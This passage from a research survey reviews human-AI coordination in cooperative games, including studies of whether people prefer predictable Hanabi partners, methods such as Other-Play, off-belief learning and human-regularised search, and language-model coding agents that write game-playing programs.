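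Klein and colleagues base their claim on an analysis of cases such as relay races, traffic and football coaching, not on experiments. They ask only for a "reasonable" level of predictability, which leaves open how much is best. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) observe that few studies had tested how a partner's predictability affects a team's results, or whether people want it when they are not just answering a survey.

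### Twenty-nine players and two partners

In an early test of what people think of Hanabi partners, Siu and colleagues (2021) compared SmartBot, a rule-based program that uses common human conventions, with an agent trained by Other-Play, which discourages arbitrary conventions. They expected people to prefer the Other-Play agent because its training was meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners.

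Each of the 29 participants played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), although this doesn't prove that the agents were equally good partners. When participants compared the two agents directly, they still clearly favoured SmartBot on all seven questions about preference, trust, mutual understanding, skill and reliability. Only the question about mental workload showed no clear difference.

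Three participants scored 24 out of 25 with the Other-Play agent in at least one game but still preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed. The table gives their total scores over three games.

| Participant | With Other-Play | With SmartBot |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 |
| 19 | 68 | 48 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 |

The 19 experienced players, who rated their own experience above 5 on a seven-point scale, scored the Other-Play agent much lower than the ten novices did on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding. The two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, and that this knowledge is less useful when they can't read their partner's play.

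Participants' comments fit that explanation. One complained about the Other-Play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Some found that playing with it took little effort because they had given up trying to coordinate.

The study is weaker evidence about predictability in particular. It measured predictability by asking which agent was more "reliable", and people may use that word for a partner that plays well. The two agents also differed in many other ways, so the preference could have had several causes.

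### Eight agents and 241 players

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Their eight agents included SmartBot, an Other-Play agent, three agents trained by off-belief learning, and one that chose legal moves at random. Each participant played four games with one agent and four with another, and the first game with each was practice. Participants then rated both agents on teamwork, mutual understanding, trust, predictability and likely future performance. The researchers added up these answers to get a teamwork rating from 0 to 35.

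The off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings. The 2021 result had left open whether people would accept any learned agent over a rule-based one, and these ratings showed that they would in Hanabi. The ratings are also evidence against a general rule that people prefer hand-written partners. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) predicts such a preference in another cooperative game, arguing that rules taken from human strategies are easier to predict than strategies a machine has learned for itself.

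Participants in the larger study gave SmartBot and the Other-Play agent comparable teamwork ratings, so the study did not clearly replicate the earlier preference for SmartBot. Participants' experience might explain the difference. Most of the 2021 participants considered themselves highly experienced, whereas only 93 of the 241 in the later study rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more out of 7. The novices in the 2021 study also rated the two agents similarly.

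The table shows how several measures correlated with the teamwork rating when the random agent is left out.

| Measure | Correlation with rating |
|---|---|
| Score with the human partner | 0.20 |
| Agent's average score with agents from other methods | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of the agent's actions | 0.30 |
| How often it discards a card known to be playable | −0.20 |
| How often it plays a card known to be playable | 0.17 |

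Participants earned an extra dollar for every point of their average score, so they had a reason to care about results. Yet the correlation between score and ratings was 0.20, which means that score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. Two learned agents, Other-Play and Any-Play, did best when paired with agents trained by other methods, but people rated both low.

People seem to rate a partner much lower when it makes visible blunders. On the fitted line, discarding known playable cards on one more turn in a hundred is associated with a rating 9 points lower. That figure extrapolates beyond most of the data, since only the random agent did this on more than about 0.5% of turns in games with other agents. Over the range the agents covered, the fitted rating drops by about 4.5 points, which is still large for such a rare mistake. But with only seven agents, some other difference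 between them could be responsible.

More direct evidence comes from a button that participants could press when a partner's move looked questionable. Of the presses made after the agent played a card, 43% followed a card already known not to fit. Of those made after a discard, 13% followed the loss of a card known to be playable. People were therefore reacting to the mistakes themselves as well as to the final score.

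### Variety is not randomness

The strongest correlation in the table is awkward for anyone who thinks people want predictable partners, because agents with more varied actions received higher ratings. Its meaning depends on how Siu and colleagues measured variety. They used entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) · log p(a), summed over the 20 possible actions

Here p(a) is the share of the agent's moves, across many games, that were action a, regardless of the situation.

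Two simple agents show what this leaves out. One looks at its partner's hand and hints the colour of the playable card. If all five colours come up equally often, its entropy is log 5, or about 1.61 with natural logarithms, although it never acts at random. The other agent ignores the cards and tosses a coin to choose between hinting red and discarding its oldest card. Its entropy is log 2, or about 0.69, which is less than half the deterministic agent's.

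In general, the entropy of an agent's actions is the sum of two parts:

H(action) = H(action | situation) + I(action; situation)

The conditional entropy H(action | situation) is the average randomness left in the agent's action once the situation is known, and it is zero for a deterministic agent. The mutual information I(action; situation) measures how much the agent's action depends on the situation, and a good hinter needs it to be high.

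Siu and colleagues prefer to interpret their measure as diversity rather than randomness. The random agent's results support this reading. It had the highest entropy of the eight agents, at 2.91, and the lowest rating. Including it changes the correlation from 0.30 to −0.09, which is not significant. Among the others, entropy ranged from 2.56 for HolmesBot, a rule-based agent that tends to lose its games early, to 2.82 for one of the off-belief agents.

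The correlation therefore gives no reason to think that people want a partner that acts at random. They may like a partner that does different things in different situations but responds to each in a way they can understand. In support of this, agents whose actions depended more on the state of the game tended to receive higher ratings (the correlation between context independence and rating was −0.22). Siu and colleagues had to adapt the measure of context independence considerably for Hanabi, so this evidence is weaker.

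The teamwork rating was based on six statements, including "The bot is predictable", so the correlations do not separate predictability from trust or understanding. A cleaner experiment would keep an agent's conventions the same and vary only how often it randomly departs from them. Neither Hanabi study did this or included an agent trained by CFR.

### Studies that measure predictability directly

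McDonald and Gonzalez came closer to isolating predictability. Their 116 participants played Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by making and delivering soup. Each participant worked with three versions of the same AI cook. The AI had a setting for each of two tasks, putting onions in the pot and delivering dishes, which could encourage the task, discourage it or be neutral. Participants could not see the settings in one version, could see but not change them in another, and chose them in the third.

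The table shows how much higher people rated the versions with visible settings than the version with hidden settings, on a 21-point scale, after adjusting for the score.

| Version | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible settings | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Settings chosen by the participant | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |

Telling people what the partner would tend to do made it seem more predictable, but had no clear effect on how much they enjoyed working with it. Letting them choose what it would tend to do improved all three ratings. Choosing the settings did not make the partner seem significantly more predictable than just seeing them did, so people appear to value control for its own sake. Klein and colleagues had listed the ability to redirect a partner as a requirement separate from predictability.

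The participants' choices are stronger evidence that people want a predictable partner. Before the last round in each kitchen, they could pick a partner and its settings. In three of the five kitchens they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for a partner with one clear job, but the participants might also have misjudged which settings would score best. In a kitchen where the AI had to do every job itself, most people sensibly encouraged all of them.

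People can also misjudge how predictable a system is. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, showed 200 people examples from a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, then asked them to predict its labels for new reviews. Some people saw versions of the program with random noise added. More noise made their predictions worse but did not make the program feel less predictable to them. Explanations of the program's decisions changed how predictable it felt but not how well people predicted its labels.

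Only 25 people saw each noisy version, and nobody had to cooperate with the program. Even so, the result suggests that people who say in a questionnaire that a partner is predictable may not have noticed its randomness.

Schuff and colleagues also separate two reasons why a system can be hard to predict. The observer may not have seen enough of it, or it may behave inconsistently. A Hanabi agent with an unfamiliar but fixed convention is hard to predict for the first reason, so playing more games with it can help. More observation doesn't help when the behaviour is random, as with the toss of a fair coin.

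Not everyone wants complete predictability. One person interviewed by Schuff and colleagues wanted AI to be "just unpredictable enough", and gave racing games and chatbots as examples. A surprising opponent can make a race more fun, but that is weak evidence of what the same person would want from a teammate.

### What predictable play can cost

A predictable partner can be too rigid. Suppose two players repeatedly choose between two equal levers and can see each other's past choices. If one always pulls the left lever and the other copies its partner's last choice, they match from the second round at the latest. If one always pulls the left and the other always pulls the right, they never match, even though both are perfectly predictable.

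Too much flexibility fails as well. If both players copy each other and start on different levers, they swap levers every round and never match. Steady and adaptable players are useful partners for each other.

Klein and colleagues described a similar tension in 2004. The more a machine adapts to a person's way of working, the harder it may be to predict, and the more reluctant the person may become to adapt in return. Consistency and adaptation are therefore worth measuring separately, as *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) does in an Overcooked study with 73 people.

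Readable play can also use up hints, and a Hanabi team has too few to identify every card explicitly. Avoiding conventions lowers scores too. In the 2025 study, the off-belief agent that reads hints only literally averaged 21.3 points when paired with a copy of itself, while the fourth-level agent averaged 24.2.

Finally, a partner that never surprises anyone has to give up good moves that look bad. Siu and colleagues give the example of the 37th move in one of AlphaGo's games against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which observers first took for a mistake and later recognised as decisive. AlphaGo had no teammate, but in a cooperative game a person might lose trust in the partner before the move's value became clear. Siu and colleagues therefore suggest either training agents to avoid such moves or explaining the moves beforehand.

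People sometimes solve this problem by announcing that they are about to be unpredictable. Klein and colleagues mention drivers who switch on their hazard lights while rushing someone to hospital. Hanabi's rules forbid such announcements, so a player who departs from a convention has to hope that the partner can work out why.

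## Methods that make a partner easier to predict

Self-play lets an agent settle on any convention that works with its own copies. The methods in this table narrow that choice, so an unfamiliar partner is more likely to play well with the agent. Each method requires something that plain CFR does not.

| Method | What it changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | The agent trains with randomly relabelled partners | A list of the game's symmetries |
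| Off-belief learning | The agent reads past actions as if a fixed policy had produced them | A game played in turns, and a simulator |
| High-entropy training | The agent earns a large bonus for randomness while it learns | A game that noisy players can still learn |
| Human-regularised search | The agent pays a penalty for departing from human play | Records of human games |
| Coding agents | A language model writes the policy as a program | A very capable language model |

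### Other-Play

A symmetry of a game is a way of renaming its actions, observations and states that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged, such as swapping red and blue everywhere in Hanabi. If x and y are the two players' policies and u is the team's expected payoff, self-play looks for the pair with the highest u(x, y). Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead maximises

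average of u(x, φ(y)) over all symmetries φ

where φ(y) is the policy y with its labels changed by φ. If y hints red to mean "play your newest card", φ(y) might hint blue to mean the same thing. A convention that depends on a particular colour therefore earns little.

In the lever game, the symmetries are all the ways of shuffling the nine better levers. Suppose both players pull the 0.9 lever with probability q. A relabelled partner who pulls one of the other levers is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the average payoff is

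0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9

This is 0.11 when q is 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 when q is 1. Other-Play therefore picks the 0.9 lever.

A learner still has to find that maximum. The payoff falls as q rises from 0 to about 0.11, so a learner that starts with equal probabilities and takes small steps would drift towards q = 0. The same threshold applies to regret matching in this game. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, however, the Other-Play agents settled on the 0.9 lever and scored 0.9 with partners from other training runs.

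To use the method in Hanabi, the researchers gave each agent its own random renaming of the five colours in every training game. This raised the average cross-play score of their basic SAD agents from 2.5 to 15.3. For the SAD agents that also learned to predict whether their own cards were playable, the score rose from 17.7 to 22.1. Self-play scores stayed at about 24 in both cases.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. Teams averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They kept their points even if they lost all their lives, which happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Each of the 20 decks was used once with each agent, and the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 decks and tied on two. The test was small, but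 the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.004).

Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on arbitrary labels. One of the Hanabi agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours does not discourage that convention.

#### Ties between equally good policies

Treutlein and colleagues found a further problem, which they illustrate with a two-round lever game. In each round, two players choose between the same two levers, earning 1 if they match and losing 1 if they don't. They see each other's first choice before making the second.

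In the first round, the players can only guess. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Either plan earns 0.5 on average and maximises the Other-Play objective. But if one player has learned to repeat and the other to switch, they average −0.5.

Treutlein and colleagues had each designer train up to 32 policies and keep the one ranked highest by a scoring function they had all agreed on in advance. The function could be a neural network with fixed random weights. Policies chosen this way in separate runs were compatible, and together they scored close to the best possible in the game.

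"A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination" treats tie-breaking with an arbitrary scoring function as unsatisfactory, because designers who can agree on such a function are already coordinating in the way that zero-shot coordination was supposed to rule out. The paper proposes a stricter version of the problem, in which designers may share general ideas for a learning method but not code, parameters or random seeds. It also suggests that ties, not poor optimisation, may explain why basic Other-Play agents still score about eight points less in Hanabi cross-play than in self-play.

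### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning doesn't need a list of symmetries. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, changed how an agent interprets what its partners have already done. In CFR, the weight on each possible history depends on the other players' current policies. Off-belief learning replaces those policies with a fixed one, σ₀. The value of action a at information set I becomes

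Q(I, a) = Σ P₀(h | I) · u₁(h, a), summed over all histories h in I

Here P₀(h | I) is the probability of history h if everyone had followed σ₀ up to this point. The payoff u₁(h, a) is what the team can expect if the player takes action a and everyone then follows the new policy, σ₁. The new policy chooses each action with probability proportional to

exp(Q(I, a) / c)

where a small value of c makes the player choose the best action almost every time.

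In the simplest case, σ₀ chooses actions at random. The agent learns nothing from a partner's choice of hint beyond its literal content, because a random player would have been just as likely to give that hint with any other cards that fit it. The agent still expects its partners to act sensibly from then on.

For a given σ₀ and c, there is only one possible σ₁. At the last decision in a game, the values depend only on σ₀ and the rules, so these values determine the policy there. At the decision before it, the values depend on σ₀ and on the later policy, which is already determined, and the same reasoning applies back to the start of the game. Self-play doesn't start from a fixed interpretation of actions, so two opposite signalling conventions can both be stable.

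#### The cat and dog game

Hu and colleagues show the effect in a small game. Alice sees a pet that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. She can set a light to on or off, pay 5 to let Bob see the pet, or end the game for a payoff of 1. Otherwise, Bob can guess the pet, which earns 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess for 0.5.

Under self-play, the light becomes a free signal. Some runs use "on" for cat and others use it for dog, so agents from different runs earn either 10 or −10. Off-belief learning with a random σ₀ works out the values as follows:

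- **Light:** Bob treats the light as random, so a guess is worth 0 on average. He declines, and the team earns 0.5.
- **Show the pet:** Bob guesses correctly, and the team earns 10 − 5 = 5.
- **End the game:** the team earns 1.

Alice therefore always gives up points to show the pet, and agents from different training runs score 5 points with each other. The simpler method of training a best response to a random partner fails here because that partner would guess badly even after seeing the pet, so Alice ends the game for 1 point.

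#### Levels and results in Hanabi

An agent that uses only the literal meaning of hints misses useful inferences. Designers can recover some of them by repeating the procedure with σ₁ in place of σ₀. The level 1 agent tends to share useful facts, so the level 2 agent infers that a card its partner has hinted at is probably useful. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way.

The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column shows each agent's score when paired with a program that Hu and colleagues trained to imitate human play.

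| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Even level 1 scored higher with the imitator than Other-Play did, although Other-Play scored three points higher in self-play. An agent that assumes nothing about hints avoids misreading them, though it loses some points.

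The uniqueness proof for off-belief learning requires players to take turns. If they move at the same time, each choice depends on the other, and in a one-round game the method is no different from self-play. Designers can put simultaneous moves in order and hide the first until both players have chosen, but the order may affect the result. In the lever game, players using this version still don't settle on the 0.9 lever. The second player assumes that the first chose at random, and so expects 0.1 from each better lever and 0.09 from the 0.9 lever, which leaves both players guessing among the nine better levers.

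The method also needs a simulator that can replay the game from imagined hands, and a model that estimates which hands are likely. Errors in those estimates can build up. In the cat and dog game, separate runs began to diverge at higher levels because some situations arose too rarely for the agents to learn about them.

### Randomness during training

A much simpler method does even better in Hanabi cross-play. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained agents using ordinary PPO with a larger bonus for randomness than usual. PPO is the policy-gradient method that also did well in hidden-information games between opponents. The bonus is the entropy of the agent's action probabilities at each decision, multiplied by a weight α. After training, they removed the randomness by making the agent always take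 its most probable action.

Randomness seems an odd way to make partners compatible, because noise makes signals harder to read. But it hurts arbitrary conventions most, since they pay off only when the partner follows them reliably. Forkel and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which both players receive the amount shown:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
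| Action 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents in self-play settle on action 1 or action 2 and earn 2, but agents that settled on different actions lose 2 when they meet. Against a partner who chooses at random, actions 1 and 2 average only 1/3, while action 3 earns 1. Agents with a large enough bonus therefore prefer action 3, and once they always take it, they earn 1 with any partner. In experiments, this happened when α was somewhere between 1.0 and 1.2.

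Forkel and colleagues proved that every common-payoff game has such a threshold. Above it, training leads to the same policy from any starting point. That policy must treat symmetric options alike, because relabelling those options in a solution gives another solution, and there is only one. The theorem assumes an exact table of probabilities and infinitely small learning steps. An earlier version also covered noisy steps of ordinary size, but the researchers withdrew that part after finding a mistake in the proof.

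The table compares Hanabi agents trained with a weight of 0.01 and agents trained with 0.05 (0.08 for five players).

| Players | Self-play, small bonus | Cross-play, small bonus | Self-play, large bonus | Cross-play, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

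With four players, changing one number raised the cross-play score by almost 24 points and lowered the self-play score by 0.25. In the two-player game, the resulting agent scored slightly higher in cross-play than a sixth-level off-belief agent, which scored 24.30. Each two-player run took more than 40 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 240 for the off-belief agent.

#### Where it fails

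Some good policies work only if the partner rarely acts at random. Forkel and colleagues used a version of the cat and dog game in which Bob earns 1 point for declining to guess. If showing Bob the pet loses the team 3 points, Alice should do it whenever he will guess correctly more than 70% of the time. If it loses 8 points, he must be right more than 95% of the time to beat the 1 point Alice can get by ending the game. In the 8-point case, any bonus large enough to stop the players from inventing a code also makes Bob too unreliable, so Alice ends the game and the team earns 1 point when it could have earned 2.

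This method also fails in the lever game. Like regret matching, it steers agents away from the 0.9 lever when their partners choose almost evenly among the levers. Removing the randomness afterwards leaves each agent guessing which of the other nine its partner will choose.

The same problem occurs on a larger scale in Yokai, a cooperative game in which players look at face-down cards and move them to group matching colours. Forkel and colleagues closed the gap between self-play and cross-play only by using a bonus so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

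### Staying close to human play

Agents that are compatible with each other may still be poor partners for people, because human conventions are partly arbitrary. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) give language as the clearest example in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. An agent that learned to communicate by talking only to itself would almost certainly not speak English.

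Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, dealt with this by changing what the agent maximises. They first trained a network to imitate human players, which gives a human policy τ. Their method, piKL, then looks for a policy σ that maximises

u(σ) − λ · Σ σ(a) · log(σ(a) / τ(a)), summed over all actions a

Here u(σ) is the expected payoff against the other players. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when σ equals τ and grows as they move apart. The weight λ sets how much the agent gives up to stay close to human play. If the other players' policies are fixed, the best σ gives each action a probability proportional to

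τ(a) · exp(u(a) / λ)

Suppose two players choose between two equal levers and earn 1 if they match, and people pull the left lever 60% of the time. With a partner who does the same, pulling left earns 0.6 on average and pulling right earns 0.4. With λ = 1 the agent pulls the left lever 65% of the time, with λ = 0.1 about 92%, and with λ close to zero almost always. The anchor to human play determines which equilibrium the agent chooses. Plain regret matching, starting from equal probabilities and training with a copy of itself, would stay at 50%.

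#### Still a regret-minimising method

The version of piKL for simultaneous-move games modifies Hedge, a regret-minimising algorithm. Jacob and colleagues proved that its total regret, including the penalty, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so its average regret approaches zero. The divergence from the human policy is at most about D/λ, where D is an upper bound on the player's possible reward. In two-player zero-sum games, the average policies are still close to a Nash equilibrium if λ is small.

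CFR agents are hard to predict because their objective gives them no reason to prefer the conventions people use. If regret minimisation itself were the cause, piKL should have the same problem. A regret-minimising algorithm can produce a human-like partner if its payoffs reward human-like play.

The proof covers only games in which all players choose once, at the same time. Jacob and colleagues left games with several decisions in a row to future work. The proof therefore shows that regret minimisation is compatible with predictable play, but it does not provide an anchored version of CFR.

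#### Results in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe but can rarely win without help. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they can cooperate only through their moves.

Jacob and colleagues measured how often each program's top-ranked orders matched the orders people gave in 226 games. They also measured each program's score across 700 games against six copies of the human-imitating network.

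| Penalty weight λ | Prediction of human moves | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (pure imitation) | High | Low |
| 0.1 | About the same as imitation | 1.4 times that of imitation |
| 0.001 | About 6% better than with no penalty | About 5% better than with no penalty |
| 0 (plain Hedge or regret matching) | Low | High |

A small penalty improved both measures compared with none, so here the agent did not have to give up strength to become more human-like.

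Bakhtin and colleagues used this idea in self-play training for a program called Diplodocus. The program models other players as having a range of penalty weights, from strongly human-like to strongly reward-seeking, and uses a very low weight for its own moves. They tested two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, so an even share of the points was 14.3%.

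| Program | Human data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty during training and play | 27% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty during training and play | 26% ± 4 |
| BRBot | Best response to the imitator | 23% ± 4 |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3 |

The two Diplodocus versions ranked first and third among players with at least five games, after adjusting for their opponents' strength. The margins of error are too wide to conclude that they were better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot.

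DORA is the most useful comparison because it searches with plain regret matching. It had been superhuman in a two-player zero-sum version of Diplomacy, but among six people it scored slightly less than an even share. DORA also learned without any human games, so the lack of a penalty is not its only difference from Diplodocus. Starting from human data was not enough, however. In a separate test among programs, one that started from human data but had no penalty for moving away from human play scored 15%, compared with 28% and 29% for the Diplodocus versions.

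#### Results with people in Hanabi

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, adapted piKL to Hanabi with a three-step method called piKL3:

1. Train an imitator on about 240,000 human games, then use search with various penalty weights to produce models of players with different levels of skill.
2. Train an agent to play well with those models, with a small penalty for departing from human play.
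3. Search again during play to avoid serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

The Hanabi results are evidence for anchoring to human play in general, because the search in these steps does not minimise regret. Each of 56 testers played one game with a human expert, one with piKL3 and one with BR-BC, a simpler agent trained as a best response to the imitator. The players did not know who their partners were.

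| Testers | With a human expert | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The agents had higher averages than the human experts, each of whom had played for more than 500 hours. However, piKL3's lead of 2.6 points is only about 1.4 standard errors if the two averages are treated as independent, so it may be due to chance. The experts did much better with one another than with either agent. Hu and colleagues think this is because experts play more predictably and have settled on a few well-known sets of conventions.

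In a second experiment, experts played repeatedly with both agents. They averaged 22.2 with piKL3 and 21.2 with BR-BC, and got a perfect score in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with BR-BC. Neither difference is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.097 and 0.058). piKL3's main drawback is the amount of human data it needs.

### Programs written by language models

Language models have learned a great deal about how people cooperate. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of a game and two hours to write a program that plays it. The model could run the program with copies of itself and revise it, but the goal was to score well with programs that other runs had written. It had no access to those programs, the simulator's code or the internet. Each run also used a differently worded prompt. The finished program plays without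 the model's help.

#### Overcooked V2

Many researchers have used Overcooked, a soup-making game, to test coordination. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found that agents trained in separate runs failed there mostly because they reached situations they had not seen in training, and less because their conventions clashed. Their new version of the game adds chance events and information that only some players have. Some of its kitchens require partners to work out a convention during the game.

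The table gives average scores for Other-Play and for programs by Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model. "Best older" is the highest cross-play score among the four earlier methods that Chirra and colleagues used for comparison.

| Kitchen | Other-Play, self-play | Other-Play, cross-play | Best older, cross-play | Fable, self-play | Fable, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo cook, simple | 149 | 47 | 112 | 200 | 196 |
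| Demo cook, wide | 162 | 62 | 62 | 212 | 203 |
| Grounded coordination, simple | 122 | 4 | 46 | 134 | 134 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | 121 | −9 | 6 | 158 | 130 |
| Test-time convention, simple | 121 | −3 | 6 | 174 | 172 |
| Test-time convention, wide | 175 | −11 | 23 | 231 | 218 |

In the last two kitchens, the players have to form a convention as they play. The programs signal which convention they intend to use, check whether the partner is following it and change their behaviour if not. Fixed policies like those Other-Play produces do poorly at this.

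#### Yokai

Coding agents also did better in Yokai, where the older methods either failed to coordinate or scored poorly even in self-play. These scores are from games with two players and nine cards, in which each player perfectly remembers what they have seen.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| PPO with a large randomness bonus | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
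| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.5 | 7.3 |

In a harder version with imperfect memory, Other-Play scored zero and Fable's programs scored 6.9 in cross-play. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in that version, though over only 25 games.

#### Shared knowledge and the choice of goal

Chirra and colleagues tested whether the models did well because their training data included material about these games. When asked to name the six kitchens, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could not name any, but its programs beat all four older methods in every kitchen. The coding agents also wrote compatible programs for two kitchens that the researchers had just designed.

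Shared training data may still help more generally, by biasing separate runs towards the same natural choices. People rely on similar common knowledge when they cooperate with strangers. Programs written by models from different companies also worked well together, which is close to the stricter test that Treutlein and colleagues proposed.

The models' goal also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues told them to maximise their self-play score instead, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores. Capable models can evidently write programs that are hard for a partner to predict if their instructions don't discourage it.

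#### Hanabi with written conventions

Some Hanabi players follow a published document called the H-group conventions. Chirra and colleagues gave the beginners' part of it to some of the coding agents. They then paired the resulting programs with human-like partners: Will-Hanabi, a hand-written bot that follows the H-group conventions, and two bots from the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (AH2AC2) that learned from more than 147,000 human games.

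| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With AH2AC2 bots | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a large randomness bonus | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Fable, no conventions | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Fable, with conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid (Fable) | 24.3 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| Hybrid (Astra) | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

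In the first row, high-entropy agents from different runs coordinated almost perfectly with one another but scored only 4.4 with Will-Hanabi, so cross-play between runs can be a poor guide to performance with other partners. Written conventions raised Fable's score with Will-Hanabi by more than five points but did not help with the AH2AC2 bots, which imitate a different group of players.

Fable's programs scored about three points less in self-play than the agents that had learned from long training. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write explicit rules for everything a player can infer from a long game. Their hybrid method therefore trains a neural network by self-play and adds a penalty for departing from the program:

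loss = self-play loss − λ · average of log σ(action the program would take)

with λ = 0.2 and a large bonus for randomness. This is close to piKL, except that the anchor comes from written rules instead of human games. The hybrids kept nearly all of the self-play score and did best with both kinds of human-like partner. With Will-Hanabi, they even beat the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself.

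No people took part in these tests. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* notes that the final check on its bots is direct play between people and AI. piKL3 is the only one of these Hanabi methods that its designers tested with dozens of human partners.

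## Games with both partners and opponents

In bridge, each player has a partner who needs to understand their actions, but their two opponents see the same actions. Researchers usually study such conflicts in adversarial team games, where teammates all receive the same payoff and the opponent or rival team receives the opposite.

A team with no opponent never needs to randomise if its members have agreed on their roles. Against an opponent, a team may need to randomise, and it can often gain much more from randomness its members share than from separate random choices.

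### Matching a partner without being guessed

Suppose two teammates each choose heads or tails while an opponent tries to guess their choice. The team scores 1 if the teammates match and the opponent guesses the other side, and 0 otherwise.

If both teammates always choose heads, an opponent who knows this will guess heads and the team scores 0. If they toss separate coins, they match half the time and the opponent guesses wrong in half of those cases, for an average score of 1/4.

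No other way of randomising separately guarantees more than 1/4. If the teammates choose heads with probabilities p and q, they score pq on average when the opponent guesses tails and (1 − p)(1 − q) when it guesses heads. The product of these two scores is p(1 − p) · q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the lower score is at most 1/4.

If the teammates instead toss one coin before the game and both follow it, they always match and score 1/2. The opponent can know the plan, as long as it does not see how the coin lands.

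A team-maxmin equilibrium is the best result a team can guarantee when its members randomise separately. Von Stengel and Koller introduced the idea in 1997. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) extended it to games with several decisions and compared it with two alternatives. In one, the team draws a joint plan at random before play, and each member follows their own part. In the other, teammates can also send each other private messages during play.

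The table adds a third teammate, a spy, to show the difference. The spy sees the opponent's guess before the other two choose but has no move. The last column applies to games against a single opponent.

| What teammates can share | Score | Finding the best strategy |
|---|---|---|
| No random plan or messages | 1/4 | NP-hard |
| A random plan before play | 1/2 | NP-hard |
| Messages during play | 1 | Polynomial time |

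A team-maxmin equilibrium is also the Nash equilibrium that is best for the team, as Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) explain in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*. Other equilibria can be much worse for the team. In one equilibrium of the coin game without the spy, both teammates choose heads and the opponent guesses heads. The team scores 0, and neither teammate can improve the score by switching alone because their choices would no longer match.

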